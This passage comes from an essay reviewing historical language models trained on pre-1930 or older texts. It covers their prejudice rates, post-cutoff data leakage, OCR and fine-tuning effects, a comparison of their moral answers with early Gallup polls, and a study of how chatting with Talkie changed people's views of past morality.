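Besides testing the pair of prompts, Kocur tried to measure how often the largest model produced prejudiced text. He took openings from documents that he had kept out of training and that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and had the model generate 2,577 continuations. Using a word list, he found 320 continuations (12.4%) that mentioned such a group. He then read 32 of the 320 in random order, with the suspicious words unmarked, and judged three prejudiced by a written standard.

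The overall rate is the product of two shares:

P(prejudiced) = P(names a group) × P(prejudiced | names a group)

With these figures, the overall rate is 0.124 × 3/32, or about 1.2% of continuations. Kocur doesn't state this product, probably because the second share is so uncertain. Three cases out of 32 are compatible with a share from about 3% to 24%, so the overall rate could be between roughly 0.4% and 3%. Reading all 320 would have reduced the uncertainty in the second share to roughly three percentage points either way, if the share stayed near 9%.

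Automated judges did not solve the problem, because the measured rate of prejudice depended heavily on which model was used. Five modern language models applied the same standard to 301 continuations from an earlier version of the word list. The strictest labelled 39.9% of them prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3%.

Even a precise figure would describe only this model with these openings. Kocur avoided steering the model by leaving out documents that name a group, but those were also where prejudice was most likely to appear, so his figure is probably too low as an estimate for Polish print as a whole. The word list would also miss slurs made by allusion.

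To measure prevalence, researchers would first specify whose views they meant, for instance those in newspaper items printed in Galicia between 1900 and 1914. They would draw openings at random from these items, so that items mentioning Jews appear in their natural proportion. Readers who know the period would judge the continuations without knowing which openings they followed. At least two readers should judge each continuation, since one person's sense of what was hostile in 1905 is unreliable.

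Above all, the readers should also judge real passages from the same newspapers, mixed in with the generated ones. If 4% of the real passages and 12% of the generated ones were hostile, the model would be exaggerating the newspapers' hostility. Kocur made this kind of comparison for spelling, but not for prejudice. He counted an ending that writers of the time spelled in two ways, and found the newer spelling in 27% of cases in the model's text and 33% in real text he had held back, which is close given the small samples.

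Once the readers have judged a large random sample of real passages, they already know how common the view was in the newspapers and hardly need the model. The model could be useful for questions that the newspapers seldom discussed directly, after passing the test on questions that they did. Most of the hopes for these models depend on success carrying over from one kind of question to the other, and whether it does is still unknown.

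Estimating the population's views from newspapers would also require weighting the sample by region, since one Kraków library's collection shouldn't be taken to represent Warsaw and Poznań, and by circulation, since a paper with 20,000 buyers reached more people than one with 500. People can buy a paper without agreeing with it, so the result would still need a check against something they did, such as voting for an antisemitic candidate or joining a boycott.

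### Whether to filter what the models write

The builders of these models mostly oppose removing the prejudice. Grigorian and Yaghoobian call their policy "archival honesty". They argue that training a Victorian model to avoid offensive output, as commercial developers train theirs, would stop scholars from using it to study how racism and imperialism worked, and would falsify the historical record. Kocur agrees that suppressing such text would spoil the models for research. In his study, that kind of training might reduce the rate he tried to measure to zero for reasons unrelated to Poland.

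This is a good argument against retraining the model, but the word "record" is too strong. The tavern-keeper passage resembles things that people really printed, but the model invented the figure of 700,000 foreign Jews in 2026, in the style of an old article. A reader who thinks the figure comes from a period source has learned something false about both Jews and Galicia. Unfiltered output contains the model's errors as well as the period's prejudices, and an ordinary reader can't tell them apart.

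The case for restricting access depends on who will use the model. Kocur distinguishes between giving a documented model to researchers and running a public chatbot that may insult someone who never raised the subject. He advises against any public interactive version without a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is. Grigorian and Yaghoobian don't want such models widely deployed as chatbots either, so the two positions are closer than the phrase "archival honesty" suggests. The kind of filter Kocur has in mind blocks some of the model's output to the public without changing the weights, and researchers can switch it off.

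There is still disagreement about who should have access to the weights. Kocur and the TimeCapsule pair have published theirs, so anyone can ignore the advice and build the chatbot. The added danger seems small because the original newspapers are free to read online and these models write clumsily. Larger period models will write better, which may increase the danger.

Göttlich and colleagues chose controlled access for Ranke-4B instead. Some readers on Hacker News were annoyed that they had been invited to interview people from 1913 but couldn't use the model, while one defended the caution as prudent. The policy also hinders research. Ranke-4B is the only one of the three models built to answer moral questions in conversation, and outside researchers need both its base model and its chat version to find out how much of an answer comes from 1913 and how much from GPT-5.

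## Talkie-1930: how later knowledge and modern manners get in

Unlike Ranke-4B, Talkie can be tested by outsiders, because its developers released both the base model and a conversational version. They also published an account of the faults they had found. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced the model in April. Nick Levine has worked as a financial historian, David Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Alec Radford was the principal author of OpenAI's GPT-2.

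Talkie's developers built it mainly to study AI. In one test, they gave it a few short computer programs to see whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could write another. It could write one-line programs and make small changes to the examples. Such a test hardly depends on whose opinions the old books express, but that is the most important question for a historian of morals.

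### A cutoff set by copyright

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model that was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team ended the training data at the close of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date, so the year has no special significance in the history of opinion.

Much of the corpus comes from Harvard. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, the university's library supplied a dataset of nearly a million volumes and more than seven million judicial decisions. The team hasn't released the training text or said how much of it each kind of source makes up. In a blog note also called *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) pointed out that all of the text is out of copyright and hoped the team would publish it.

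In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), doctoral students in history and computer science, object to both the secrecy and the choice of sources. They argue that the team took what was easy to find, which left out handwritten and non-English sources. Chloë Farr had met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. By her account, they showed only vague interest. The team says it kept to English because its members can only check documents in a language they know well.

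Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could gather well over a trillion tokens. No such model seems to have appeared. In October, the historian Benjamin Breen was still experimenting with the original model in *Who does Talkie say it is?*

The team also released a "modern twin" with the same design and training computation, but trained on web pages. TimeCapsule had no such twin, which made its comparison with BERT hard to interpret. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing the questions that make no sense for 1930 closes about half of the gap in knowledge.

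Using the twin to measure moral change is risky because the two corpora differ in subject matter as well as date, as the team warns on its code page, talkie. If Talkie's output is harsher about breach of contract than its twin's, the cause could be the period or the many court decisions in its training data. The twin also exists only as a base model, so a researcher would have to compare it with Talkie's base model, not its conversational version, by measuring the likelihood each assigns to moral statements.

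### Text from after 1930

Besides misdated books and modern prefaces, journals and annual reports can bring later text into a corpus, because a catalogue may date a whole series by the year it began. TypewriterLM's team discovered this when an early version of their 1913 model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *A Language Model from 1913* traces the answer to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which passed the date filter because it began in 1789. About 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the same Harvard book collection that Talkie's team used, so Talkie may well have the same fault.

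Talkie's team tried to catch later documents with a filter based on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words such as the three-word "Second World War". Such a filter looks for phrases typical of later writing and rejects documents that appear too modern. But it judges whole documents, so it could easily miss a two-page introduction from 1955 at the front of a 600-page novel from 1880. It is also much better at catching names and events than values, since an introduction that regrets the author's narrow view of women may use only phrases that could have been printed in 1925.

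The filter missed some things. When the team asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of the New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, but both passed in 1933, so it had probably seen only scattered references. The announcement's text attributes this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but a caption attributes it to the final model. Either way, Levine and colleagues say the final model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

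TypewriterLM's developers tested how common such leaks are by asking several historical language models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They used a modern model to judge whether each answer included correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% |
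| TypewriterLM, conversational (larger tuning set) | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score in the last column means very little, because it could hardly answer questions about its own period either. Talkie's 0.9% is about nine answers and TypewriterLM's 0.6% is about seven, too few to tell which corpus is cleaner.

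A leak that affects nine answers in a thousand is probably harmless for many questions, but it could matter a great deal on subjects that people before 1931 rarely wrote about. Suppose that 0.1% of Talkie's corpus, or 260 million tokens, is later text. Suppose also that the old texts devote one token in a million to some subject, such as whether governments should outlaw racial discrimination by employers, and the later texts devote one in a thousand. Each set of texts then contains about 260,000 tokens on the subject, so half of the model's training text about it is modern. These figures are invented, but the problem is real, because researchers most want to ask these models questions that nobody asked at the time.

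TypewriterLM's developers acknowledge that their tests might miss social values that leaked in from later periods. To find them, someone would have to ask the model particular moral questions and judge whether its answers fit the period.

### Testing a cutoff in Chinese

The most careful study of a cutoff so far, Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026), describes a model with 983 million weights, trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected as predating 1840. The open collections of old Chinese texts have no publication dates, so in a first attempt Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, but the reign name for 1875–1908 appeared in it more than 2,600 times.

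Liu then had a modern language model sort most of the books using their title, category and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that contained names from later periods. Checking the new corpus for the same names would only have shown that the deletion had worked, so Liu looked for other signs of later text. Liu found at least four books that may date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Levine and colleagues report no comparable audit of Talkie's corpus.

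The test of the finished model uses surprisal, which measures how improbable the model found a text. A character with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in two costs 1 bit. Liu took a history of China's last dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, and computed

r = (Lüshi's bits per character) / (a modern model's bits per character)

for the passages about each year. Dividing by the modern model's figure allows for passages that are hard for any model, such as lists of names. For events up to 1820, r was 0.958, and for events after 1840 it was 1.326, which is 1.38 times as high. Four modern models, compared with the same reference, gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.01.

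So Lüshi-1840 does predict text from the later period less well, but its predictions start to worsen before 1840 because the court chronicles in its corpus stop at 1820. Liu therefore puts the boundary nearer 1820 and says the test measures which sources a model was trained on, not a single year when its knowledge ends.

Liu also trained smaller models to test the effect of extra text. A model trained on the 1840 corpus had a ratio of 1.33. Another, trained on the same corpus plus later court records and books, had a ratio of 1.16. The additions lengthened the corpus by only 2.7% but removed about half of the excess above 1. This was partly because the court records are close to the sources of the test passages, but it is still good evidence that a little text on the right subject can considerably change a model's knowledge of that subject.

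None of Liu's tests could detect the late books and notes that the audit had found. This also limits what we can learn from the Talkie team's test, which measured surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, yet the same model has information about the United Nations.

A researcher could study moral leakage with small models like Liu's. They could train two small versions of Talkie, one with a known amount of 1950s writing added to its training data, and compare the likelihoods the two assign to the same moral statements. If the likelihoods barely differed, a leak of that size would be much less worrying.

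### Garbled pages

All of Talkie's training text began on paper, and the OCR software that transcribed it made many mistakes. On one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". To measure the effect of such errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw OCR reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Removing typical errors with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to about 70%.

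For moral history, the uneven spread of these errors is a bigger concern than the average. Older OCR programs can handle a clean, single-column page but struggle with complicated layouts. They will usually transcribe a well-printed book of sermons more accurately than a cheap newspaper with six narrow columns and smudged ink, so the model probably learns more from a page of the sermons. TypewriterLM's developers kept only Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, which is sensible for training but may also favour the better publishers.

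The team avoided newer transcription programs because they insert modern facts, probably because these programs are themselves language models. They predict each word partly from the image of the page and partly from what usually comes next in their mostly modern training text. Where the ink is faint, the result depends mostly on the training text. On a page from 1920, for example, an unreadable phrase after "soldiers who fell in the" might be transcribed as "First World War", although most English writers then said "the Great War".

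A reader can see that "^reen" is an error, but neither a spelling check nor a person skimming the page would catch "First World War". The team is now developing its own OCR program for old print.

### Learning conversation from etiquette books

To make the base model conversational without using modern sample conversations, the team extracted questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. The books included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and a letter-writing guide from 1900.

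This keeps out modern facts, but an etiquette manual isn't morally neutral. It prescribes how a person ought to treat guests, servants, strangers and the opposite sex, usually without giving reasons or mentioning that anyone disagrees. It also describes the conduct its author wanted to see, which often differed from how people behaved. Readers bought such books because they didn't already know or follow the rules. Fables are just as plainly moral, since many end by stating a lesson.

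Fine-tuning on this material teaches a model more than the format of an answer. If the sample reply to "May a lady…?" is always a firm rule, the model learns to answer such questions with firm rules. Its base model may have been trained on novels and court cases in which ladies behaved in many different ways, but very little of that will show in conversation. The model's confident tone may therefore reflect the style of the manuals rather than agreement among people in 1930.

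The next stage brought in a modern judge. The team wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, had Talkie produce replies, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to judge them. Training then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the same method ProgressGym used. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, it increases

log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))

where p is the current probability of a reply and p₀ is its probability before this stage. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a last round, the team fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

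Claude was asked to rate how well the replies followed instructions, not whether they were morally good. But the formula includes only the two replies, not the reason one was preferred. If Claude slightly favoured replies that sounded balanced or kind, training would have strengthened those qualities too. Levine and colleagues admit that this stage "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". They give the example of the 7-billion-weight version, which spoke in listicles, the numbered lists of popular websites, after this training.

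A slight softening in the model's answers about divorce would be harder to notice than a listicle, and the team reports no before-and-after test for it.

There is some evidence that the softening didn't go very far. Polay and colleagues reproduce an answer in which Talkie refuses to let a black professor teach its child and recommends separating the races. After the release, the team added a second model to the public website to hide such replies behind a warning and a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues think this is too little and note that safety training is standard for chatbots. The team had said that such training would bias the model, but Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already biased it. They are right about the texts, but safety training would make Talkie worse evidence of past views. They also suggest a warning that the answer reflects a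 narrow part of the past, which would improve the website without changing the model.

TypewriterLM's developers tried to keep modern wording out of the answers altogether. They accepted a sample answer y, based on an old passage p, only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to come from the passage. A program threw out every answer that broke the rule. This produced a set of 1,000 examples, to which the developers added 30 dialogues, some from catechisms and some from Parliament. They then trained their own 1913 base model to write questions for old answers and built a second set of about 288,000 pairs.

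The rule reduced performance surprisingly little. On a test of following instructions, the model trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from Talkie on three of four measures, although Talkie is nearly twice its size. The model trained on the small set did clearly worse.

The rule strictly limits which words an answer can use but doesn't check what they mean in combination. From a passage stating that "the servant is not the equal of his master", it would accept "the servant is the equal of his master", because every word appears in the passage. Claude Opus also wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, with human reviewers checking them, and modern models chose which pairs to keep, so a modern sense of what makes a good question still affects the result. Even so, this method seems clearly better than letting a modern model rate free replies, as Talkie's team did. That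 team hopes to replace Claude with a vintage model as judge.

### An answer from no particular year

Even if its corpus contained nothing written after the cutoff, Talkie would not reflect the outlook of 1930, because the corpus, like Ranke-4B's, also includes writing from many earlier decades. The website's slogan, "an LM from 1930", suggests otherwise, as Polay and colleagues complain.

Breen, an unpaid adviser, tested Talkie before its release. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* he reports asking it a hundred times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. When asked for the current president, it sometimes gave Herbert Hoover, which is right for 1930. Another time it gave Buchanan, with Lincoln as his expected successor, which was true only for a few months in 1860 and 1861. Breen calls the model "a free-floating index" of ideas from the nineteenth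 and early twentieth centuries.

A median of 1860 is odd because publishers printed more every decade, so the corpus probably contains more text from its later years. *Chronologic* finds that Talkie tends to sound too modern when asked for a nineteenth-century passage and is only modestly good at matching a given decade. Breen's explanation is that the base model represents the 1920s well, but the etiquette books have shifted the conversational version towards the late Victorian period. Beadle's manual, from 1859, fits this explanation well, but the other books the team names date from about 1895 to 1914. Asking the base model to complete a sentence about the current year would help to test the explanation.

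The effect on moral answers can be written as a weighted average:

P(answer | question) = Σ_d P(d | question) × P(answer | question, d)

where d stands for a decade and P(d | question) is how strongly the question calls up that decade's writing. Take an invented case with only two decades. Of the relevant texts, 90% condemn divorce in the 1850s and 40% do in the 1920s. If the question draws 60% on the 1850s and 40% on the 1920s, the model condemns divorce 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. That figure describes neither decade. If the researcher rewrites the question in the language of the 1920s and the weights become 20% and 80%, condemnation falls to 50%, though not one text has changed.

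Breen found that wording had a similar effect on poems. A prompt that capitalized "Discoveries" produced Victorian verse in the manner of Tennyson, and a more modern prompt produced something closer to the 1920s. TypewriterLM also mixes periods. When its developers asked it to define words, it described a "train" as cars behind a locomotive but a "coach" as a two-wheeled vehicle with two horses. Its corpus runs from 1700 to 1913 and is mostly nineteenth-century text, so its output doesn't reflect a specifically 1913 viewpoint, just as Talkie's doesn't reflect a specifically 1930 one.

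Talkie also doesn't always answer as the same speaker. Breen asked 70 copies of it for their age, profession and home. The personas they described were overwhelmingly male, surprisingly often lived in London, and tended to be physicians, journalists or gentlemen. In the October experiment, he asked "Who are you?" while changing the activity of single neurons in the model. He notes that even without this change, Talkie normally answers as some historical person or profession. A hundred replies to a moral question may therefore come from a hundred different imagined speakers, most of them the kind of man who published books.

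Breen suggests training models on single decades. This would reduce the blending, but each model would have far less text to train on, and lack of text is already the main reason these models are weaker than modern ones. A book printed in 1925 may also be a reprint of one from 1850, so the dates would need the kind of checking Liu did.

### Breen's ranking of uses

Breen ranks the possible uses from worst to best. The worst is treating the model as a substitute for reading the sources. The second worst is using it to interview a famous person, such as Lincoln, about private feelings. He says this can only produce historical fiction, because a model has no access to anyone's inner life. Both warnings apply to moral questions. A model can't show what Lincoln felt about emancipation, and its account of what Victorians in general thought needs checking against what Victorians wrote.

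He is more hopeful about using the models to study what historians call mental furniture, the assumptions and authorities that a writer of the period would have taken for granted. If a model defends corporal punishment by citing Proverbs, a historian can check whether parents' manuals did the same. The blending of decades does less harm here, because the historian uses the model only for leads and takes the evidence from dated sources. Breen ranks counterfactual questions above this use, such as how likely a model with a 1911 cutoff would consider a world war.

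His idea of changing the books used in post-training is even better. He would like to hear a Talkie that learned conversation from the testimony of witnesses and the accused in the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. This would also make a very good experiment on moral answers. If two versions with the same base model gave different answers about whether a servant may lie to protect a master, the difference could only come from post-training, and the size of such differences would show how far to trust either version.

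Breen puts simulated crowds at the top of his list. A researcher might use wills, parish registers and court testimony to simulate a thousand ordinary French people of the 1780s, and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. He says the output wouldn't reveal what happened in 1789. This is the most exciting item on his list but probably the least reliable for moral history. A will can show that a woman was a widow who owned two cows and owed money to the priest, but the model would still have to get her opinions from printed books. And when Breen left the choice of persona open, Talkie hardly ever produced a woman.

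## Twelve moral questions put to a 1930 model and checked against polls

Opinion polling began five years after Talkie's training text ends, which is close enough for researchers to compare some of the model's moral answers with what Americans told interviewers. *Time Machine Experiments*, by Hiromu Yakura, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, makes such a comparison in one paragraph of an appendix. The team, based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, mostly wanted to know how talking to Talkie affects people today, so it needed moral questions that made sense in both 1930 and 2026.

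### From 420 wordings to twelve questions

The team started with two pools of questions. The first held about 420 wordings. Some were repeated survey questions that Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) had collected for *The illusion of moral decline*, and the rest were Gallup questions from 1935 to 1969. Most of the questions from Mastroianni and Gilbert ask whether some behaviour is more common than it was ten years ago, which a model can't answer, so most of the usable questions came from Gallup.

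The second pool came from the American General Social Survey, whose relevant questions start in 1972. The survey has too many questions to read through, so the team ranked them by how much opinion had changed between the first survey and the latest, then kept the question with the largest change in each subject. This left 44 questions.

In screening the questions, the team excluded one about smoking and lung cancer because it concerned a fact, one about going to church in the last seven days because it concerned behavior, and one about whether government lotteries would encourage gambling because it called for a prediction. The team also dropped questions that depended on later events and any that Talkie answered with a description instead of a verdict.

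Forty-one questions remained, and the team chose twelve of them, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The twelve cover married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, the death penalty, euthanasia, spanking, police permits for guns, women in high office and openly gay teachers.

Talkie's answers were opposite to those of GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model used as the modern comparison, on ten of the twelve questions. The selection of questions made a result like this likely, so it may exaggerate how much morals have changed. The General Social Survey questions came from a list of those on which opinion had moved furthest. None of the twelve is about theft, lying or breaking a promise, where the two models' answers would probably have matched. Yakura and colleagues describe the set as a sample of contested positions,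 not a neutral sample of moral topics.

They also attribute the old questions to the Gallup World Poll, which must be a mistake, since Gallup only created that poll in 2005. The questions come from Gallup's American poll. *Long-Term Gallup Poll Trends*, by Newport, Moore and Saad, dates its first official question to September 1935. The wrong label doesn't affect the wordings, but it hides that everyone polled lived in the United States, whereas Talkie's imagined speakers often claim to live in London.

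### Rewording a question from 1936

In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved "of a married woman earning money in business or industry" if her husband could support her. Only 18% approved, and 72% disapproved. The team turned this into a sentence with two blanks for both the model and the participants to complete. It begins "A married woman taking a paying job" and adds that her husband can already support the household. The first blank comes after "is", and the second, after "because", is for a reason.

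The team turned each question into an unfinished sentence that kept the act, added no new vocabulary and left the verdict to whoever finished it. Leaving the verdict out is especially useful with a text predictor, because a sentence that already contains "wrong" might well push the model towards condemning the act. Gallup's 1969 question asked whether premarital sex was wrong, but the team's version names only the act.

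Even the question about married women departs slightly from these rules. It adds "paying job" and "household" and drops "business or industry". Someone in 1936 might have objected to a wife working in an office or factory but not to one who taught the piano or took in washing, and the new wording covers all of these jobs. Unemployment was also high in 1936, so some respondents may have been thinking of a man who needed the job, whereas nearly all of Talkie's text was written before the Depression.

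Other questions needed bigger changes. Gallup had asked in 1936 about "the birth control movement", a campaign that few people would recognise today, so the team asked instead about married couples limiting the number of their children. A person could approve of the practice but dislike the campaigners, so the old poll measured a slightly different opinion.

The team also reworded some sentences because of how Talkie completed them. It treated "end a pregnancy" as giving birth, so the team added "deliberately". When a sentence began with the amount a government spends on poor relief, the model supplied a word for the size of the amount. For one version of the sentence about married women, it supplied a verb under every prompt the team tried. The team wrote two to five versions of each sentence and tested them on the model before choosing one.

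### One answer out of twenty-five

The team also had difficulty getting a usable reason out of the model. When told to avoid circular reasoning, Talkie repeated words from the instruction and still argued in circles. It restated its verdict after "because" but gave an actual reason after "The reason is that". In the final procedure, Talkie therefore first completed the sentence with a one-word judgment, and the team then put that word into a second prompt that asked for a reason of at most twelve words.

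The team ran this procedure 25 times for each question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The reasons almost never repeated, so the team could only count the verdicts. They then read the answers and picked one as the reference, which participants would later have to guess. A reference had to be coherent and couldn't be empty or circular. Among the answers that met these criteria, the team preferred one on the side Talkie took most often, in words that a modern reader could understand and might guess. They didn't edit any of the answers.

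Recording only the majority verdict is reasonable for a guessing game, but a history of opinion also needs the split. Otherwise a 13 to 12 verdict counts the same as a 25 to 0 one. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and spanking fell on both sides, but the paper doesn't give the split for any question. If a model condemned something 60% of the time, the majority in a run of 25 answers would still go the other way about 15% of the time.

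GPT-5.5 often didn't take a side. In 94 of 300 early answers, it gave a verdict on the question rather than on the act. The team then restricted it to two options, for or against. Some of its ten disagreements with Talkie may therefore depend on positions it took only because of that restriction.

Yakura and colleagues are also unclear about which version of Talkie gave the answers. In one appendix, they say that the historical model has no instruction tuning, which would make it the base model. In another, they describe the version that participants used as instruction-tuned. If the answers came from the instruction-tuned version, Claude's ratings helped shape the verdicts on abortion and interracial marriage.

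### Five matches out of eight

After choosing the reference answers, the team compared the side Talkie usually took on the eight Gallup questions with the side more people took in the polls. The two were the same on five questions.

To see how impressive this is, suppose Talkie had tossed a coin for each question. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes, and the number with at least five matches is

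C(8,5) + C(8,6) + C(8,7) + C(8,8) = 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93

where C(8,5) is the number of ways to choose which five questions match. A coin would do at least as well 93 times in 256, or about 36% of the time. So the result is hardly any evidence that Talkie reproduces public opinion.

This result isn't good evidence against Talkie either, because eight questions are too few. To pass the usual test of significance, the model would have needed at least seven matches, which coin flips would produce 3.5% of the time. A model whose answers matched the public's on 80% of such questions would get seven or more only about half the time.

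The team also reports the result without the abortion question, which is five matches out of seven. Coin flips would do at least that well 23% of the time. The team set the question aside because the poll, from August 1962, was about a single case. A pregnant woman in Arizona had been taking a sleeping pill containing thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects, and went to Sweden for an abortion (Gallup, 2018). In the poll, 52% said she had done the right thing and 32% said she hadn't. Dropping the question removes a miss, so Talkie's answer can't have matched the majority's. Presumably the answer was that abortion is wrong, which could easily have been the majority view in 1930.

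All the polls came after Talkie's cutoff, some of them long after. Gallup's *In U.S., Support for Death Penalty Falls to 39-Year Low* (2011) traces the question about executing murderers back to 1936, but Lyons's *Teen Attitudes Contradict Sex-Crazed Stereotype* dates the first question about premarital sex to 1969. Opinion can reverse in that time. Most people disapproved of married women working in 1936, but 55% approved when Gallup repeated the question in 1969. A model that gave the 1936 majority's answer would match only the earlier poll.

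Yakura and colleagues used the oldest poll they could find for each topic. They describe agreement with these polls as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against the opinion of its own era.

The paper doesn't name the three misses, but a reader can narrow them down. The eight Gallup questions are probably those in the table below. The paper prints Talkie's reference answers to three of them, and all three agree with the early polls. Abortion is a miss, so the other two misses must be among the remaining four questions.

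| Subject | Early poll | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | Gallup, 1936: 59% for, 38% against | Match |
| Spanking | Gallup, 1946: 74% approved | Match |
| Interracial marriage | Gallup, 1958: 94% of white respondents disapproved | Match |
| Abortion (one case) | Gallup, 1962: 52% right, 32% wrong | Miss |
| Married women's paid work | Gallup, 1936: 18% approved, 72% disapproved | Unclear |
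| Euthanasia | Gallup, 1947: 37% in support | Unclear |
| Premarital sex | Lyons, 1969: 68% called it wrong | Unclear |
| Contraception | Asked in 1936 about the birth control movement | Unclear |

If this list is right, the very crude rule of always taking the traditional side would have matched the polls better than Talkie did. Following it means approving of the death penalty and spanking and condemning everything else. The rule matches at least six of the eight polls, whatever people thought of the birth control movement.

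The paper doesn't report GPT-5.5's score on the same polls, which would be another useful comparison. The two models disagreed on ten of the twelve questions, so GPT-5.5 could have matched anywhere from one to five polls and may have done as well as Talkie.

One of the three known matches may also not be a moral judgment. Talkie's answer was that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". That is a prediction about how such marriages turn out, and the team had excluded poll questions that asked for predictions.

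Other early polls would make a harder test. In 1937, Gallup found that 66% of Americans wanted to let women serve on juries, but only 33% would vote for a qualified woman for president. In 1938, 37% favoured putting a woman lawyer on the Supreme Court. The traditional rule would fail on juries. A model would need to have learned which public roles people thought suitable for women to get all three right. The team took its question about women in high office from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972, although Gallup had asked about a woman president 35 years earlier. The early polls that Berinsky and colleagues cleaned up very likely contain many more questions like these.

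### What talking to Talkie did to people

The main experiment was about the belief that people are less moral than they used to be. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert found 177 questions about whether other people's morality had changed, from surveys of Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most people reported a decline. But in surveys from 1965 to 2020 about how people were behaving at the time, the answers stayed about the same. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion.

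Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated from 1 to 7 how much people valued "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. They then learned which kind of model they had. After a short chat, they tried to guess the model's verdict and reason on four of the twelve questions, with up to three attempts per question and a score after each. They ended with a free conversation and repeated the ratings. The median session took 22 minutes.

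The measure of perceived decline is

D = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

Someone who gives people today a 5 and people a century ago a 6 has a D of −1. If they lower the second rating to 4 after the conversation, D becomes +1, a change of two points.

The average change was 0.87 points with Talkie and 0.08 with GPT-5.5. The difference of 0.79 (95% CI 0.44 to 1.15) is 0.56 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The Talkie group's average D went from −0.80 to 0.07, so on average the belief in decline disappeared. Participants came to think worse of the past rather than better of the present, and their rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66.

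Reactions varied widely around the average. Changes in the Talkie group had a standard deviation of 1.80, about twice that of the other group. When the team asked directly whether people value morality less today than a century ago, the share who thought so fell from 61% to 41%, so many kept their belief. Participants in the Talkie group were more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values.

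### Corrected or persuaded

The team describes all this as reducing an illusion, which implies that participants ended up closer to the truth, but nobody knows how much people valued kindness a century ago. The surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert used to show that morality hasn't declined start in 1965, and the two researchers say there are no objective historical records of everyday morality. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* finds the survey evidence thin. By its count, only one of the American series it treats as objective evidence goes back to the 1960s, and the great majority cover 2000 to 2015.

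Mastroianni and Gilbert also found that the illusion weakens, vanishes or reverses when people judge those who lived before they were born. The oldest participant in the Talkie experiment was 83, so all the participants were judging such people. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the usual explanation, that bad memories fade faster than good ones, doesn't apply directly to a period that nobody in the study remembers.

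Participants asked Talkie about women's rights, race, homosexuality, abortion and immigration, and the guessing game covered mostly the same subjects, but the ratings were about kindness and honesty. One participant wrote that the conversation made them think about "how hard it was to be a woman". Someone who learns that could reasonably rate the past as less kind, since keeping women out of work and politics was unkind to them. But people in 1930 could have held all of Talkie's views and still have been honest in business and good to their neighbours.

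The old surveys suggest that people normally judge the treatment of minorities separately from how kind people are in general. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's data, 59% of participants said the treatment of African Americans had improved and 50% said the same about gay people, while majorities still reported a general decline. So the conversation may have changed what participants had in mind when they heard "kind" and "good", without teaching them anything about everyday kindness in the 1920s. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects people chose may have caused part of the effect.

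Astral Codex Ten instead suggests that people may believe in decline because they judge every period by the standards they grew up with, which fits this reading. Someone who learned around 1940 that morality meant churchgoing and chastity has seen both decline. Talkie led participants to make a similar judgment in reverse, applying the standards of 2026 to 1930 on subjects where the two differ most.

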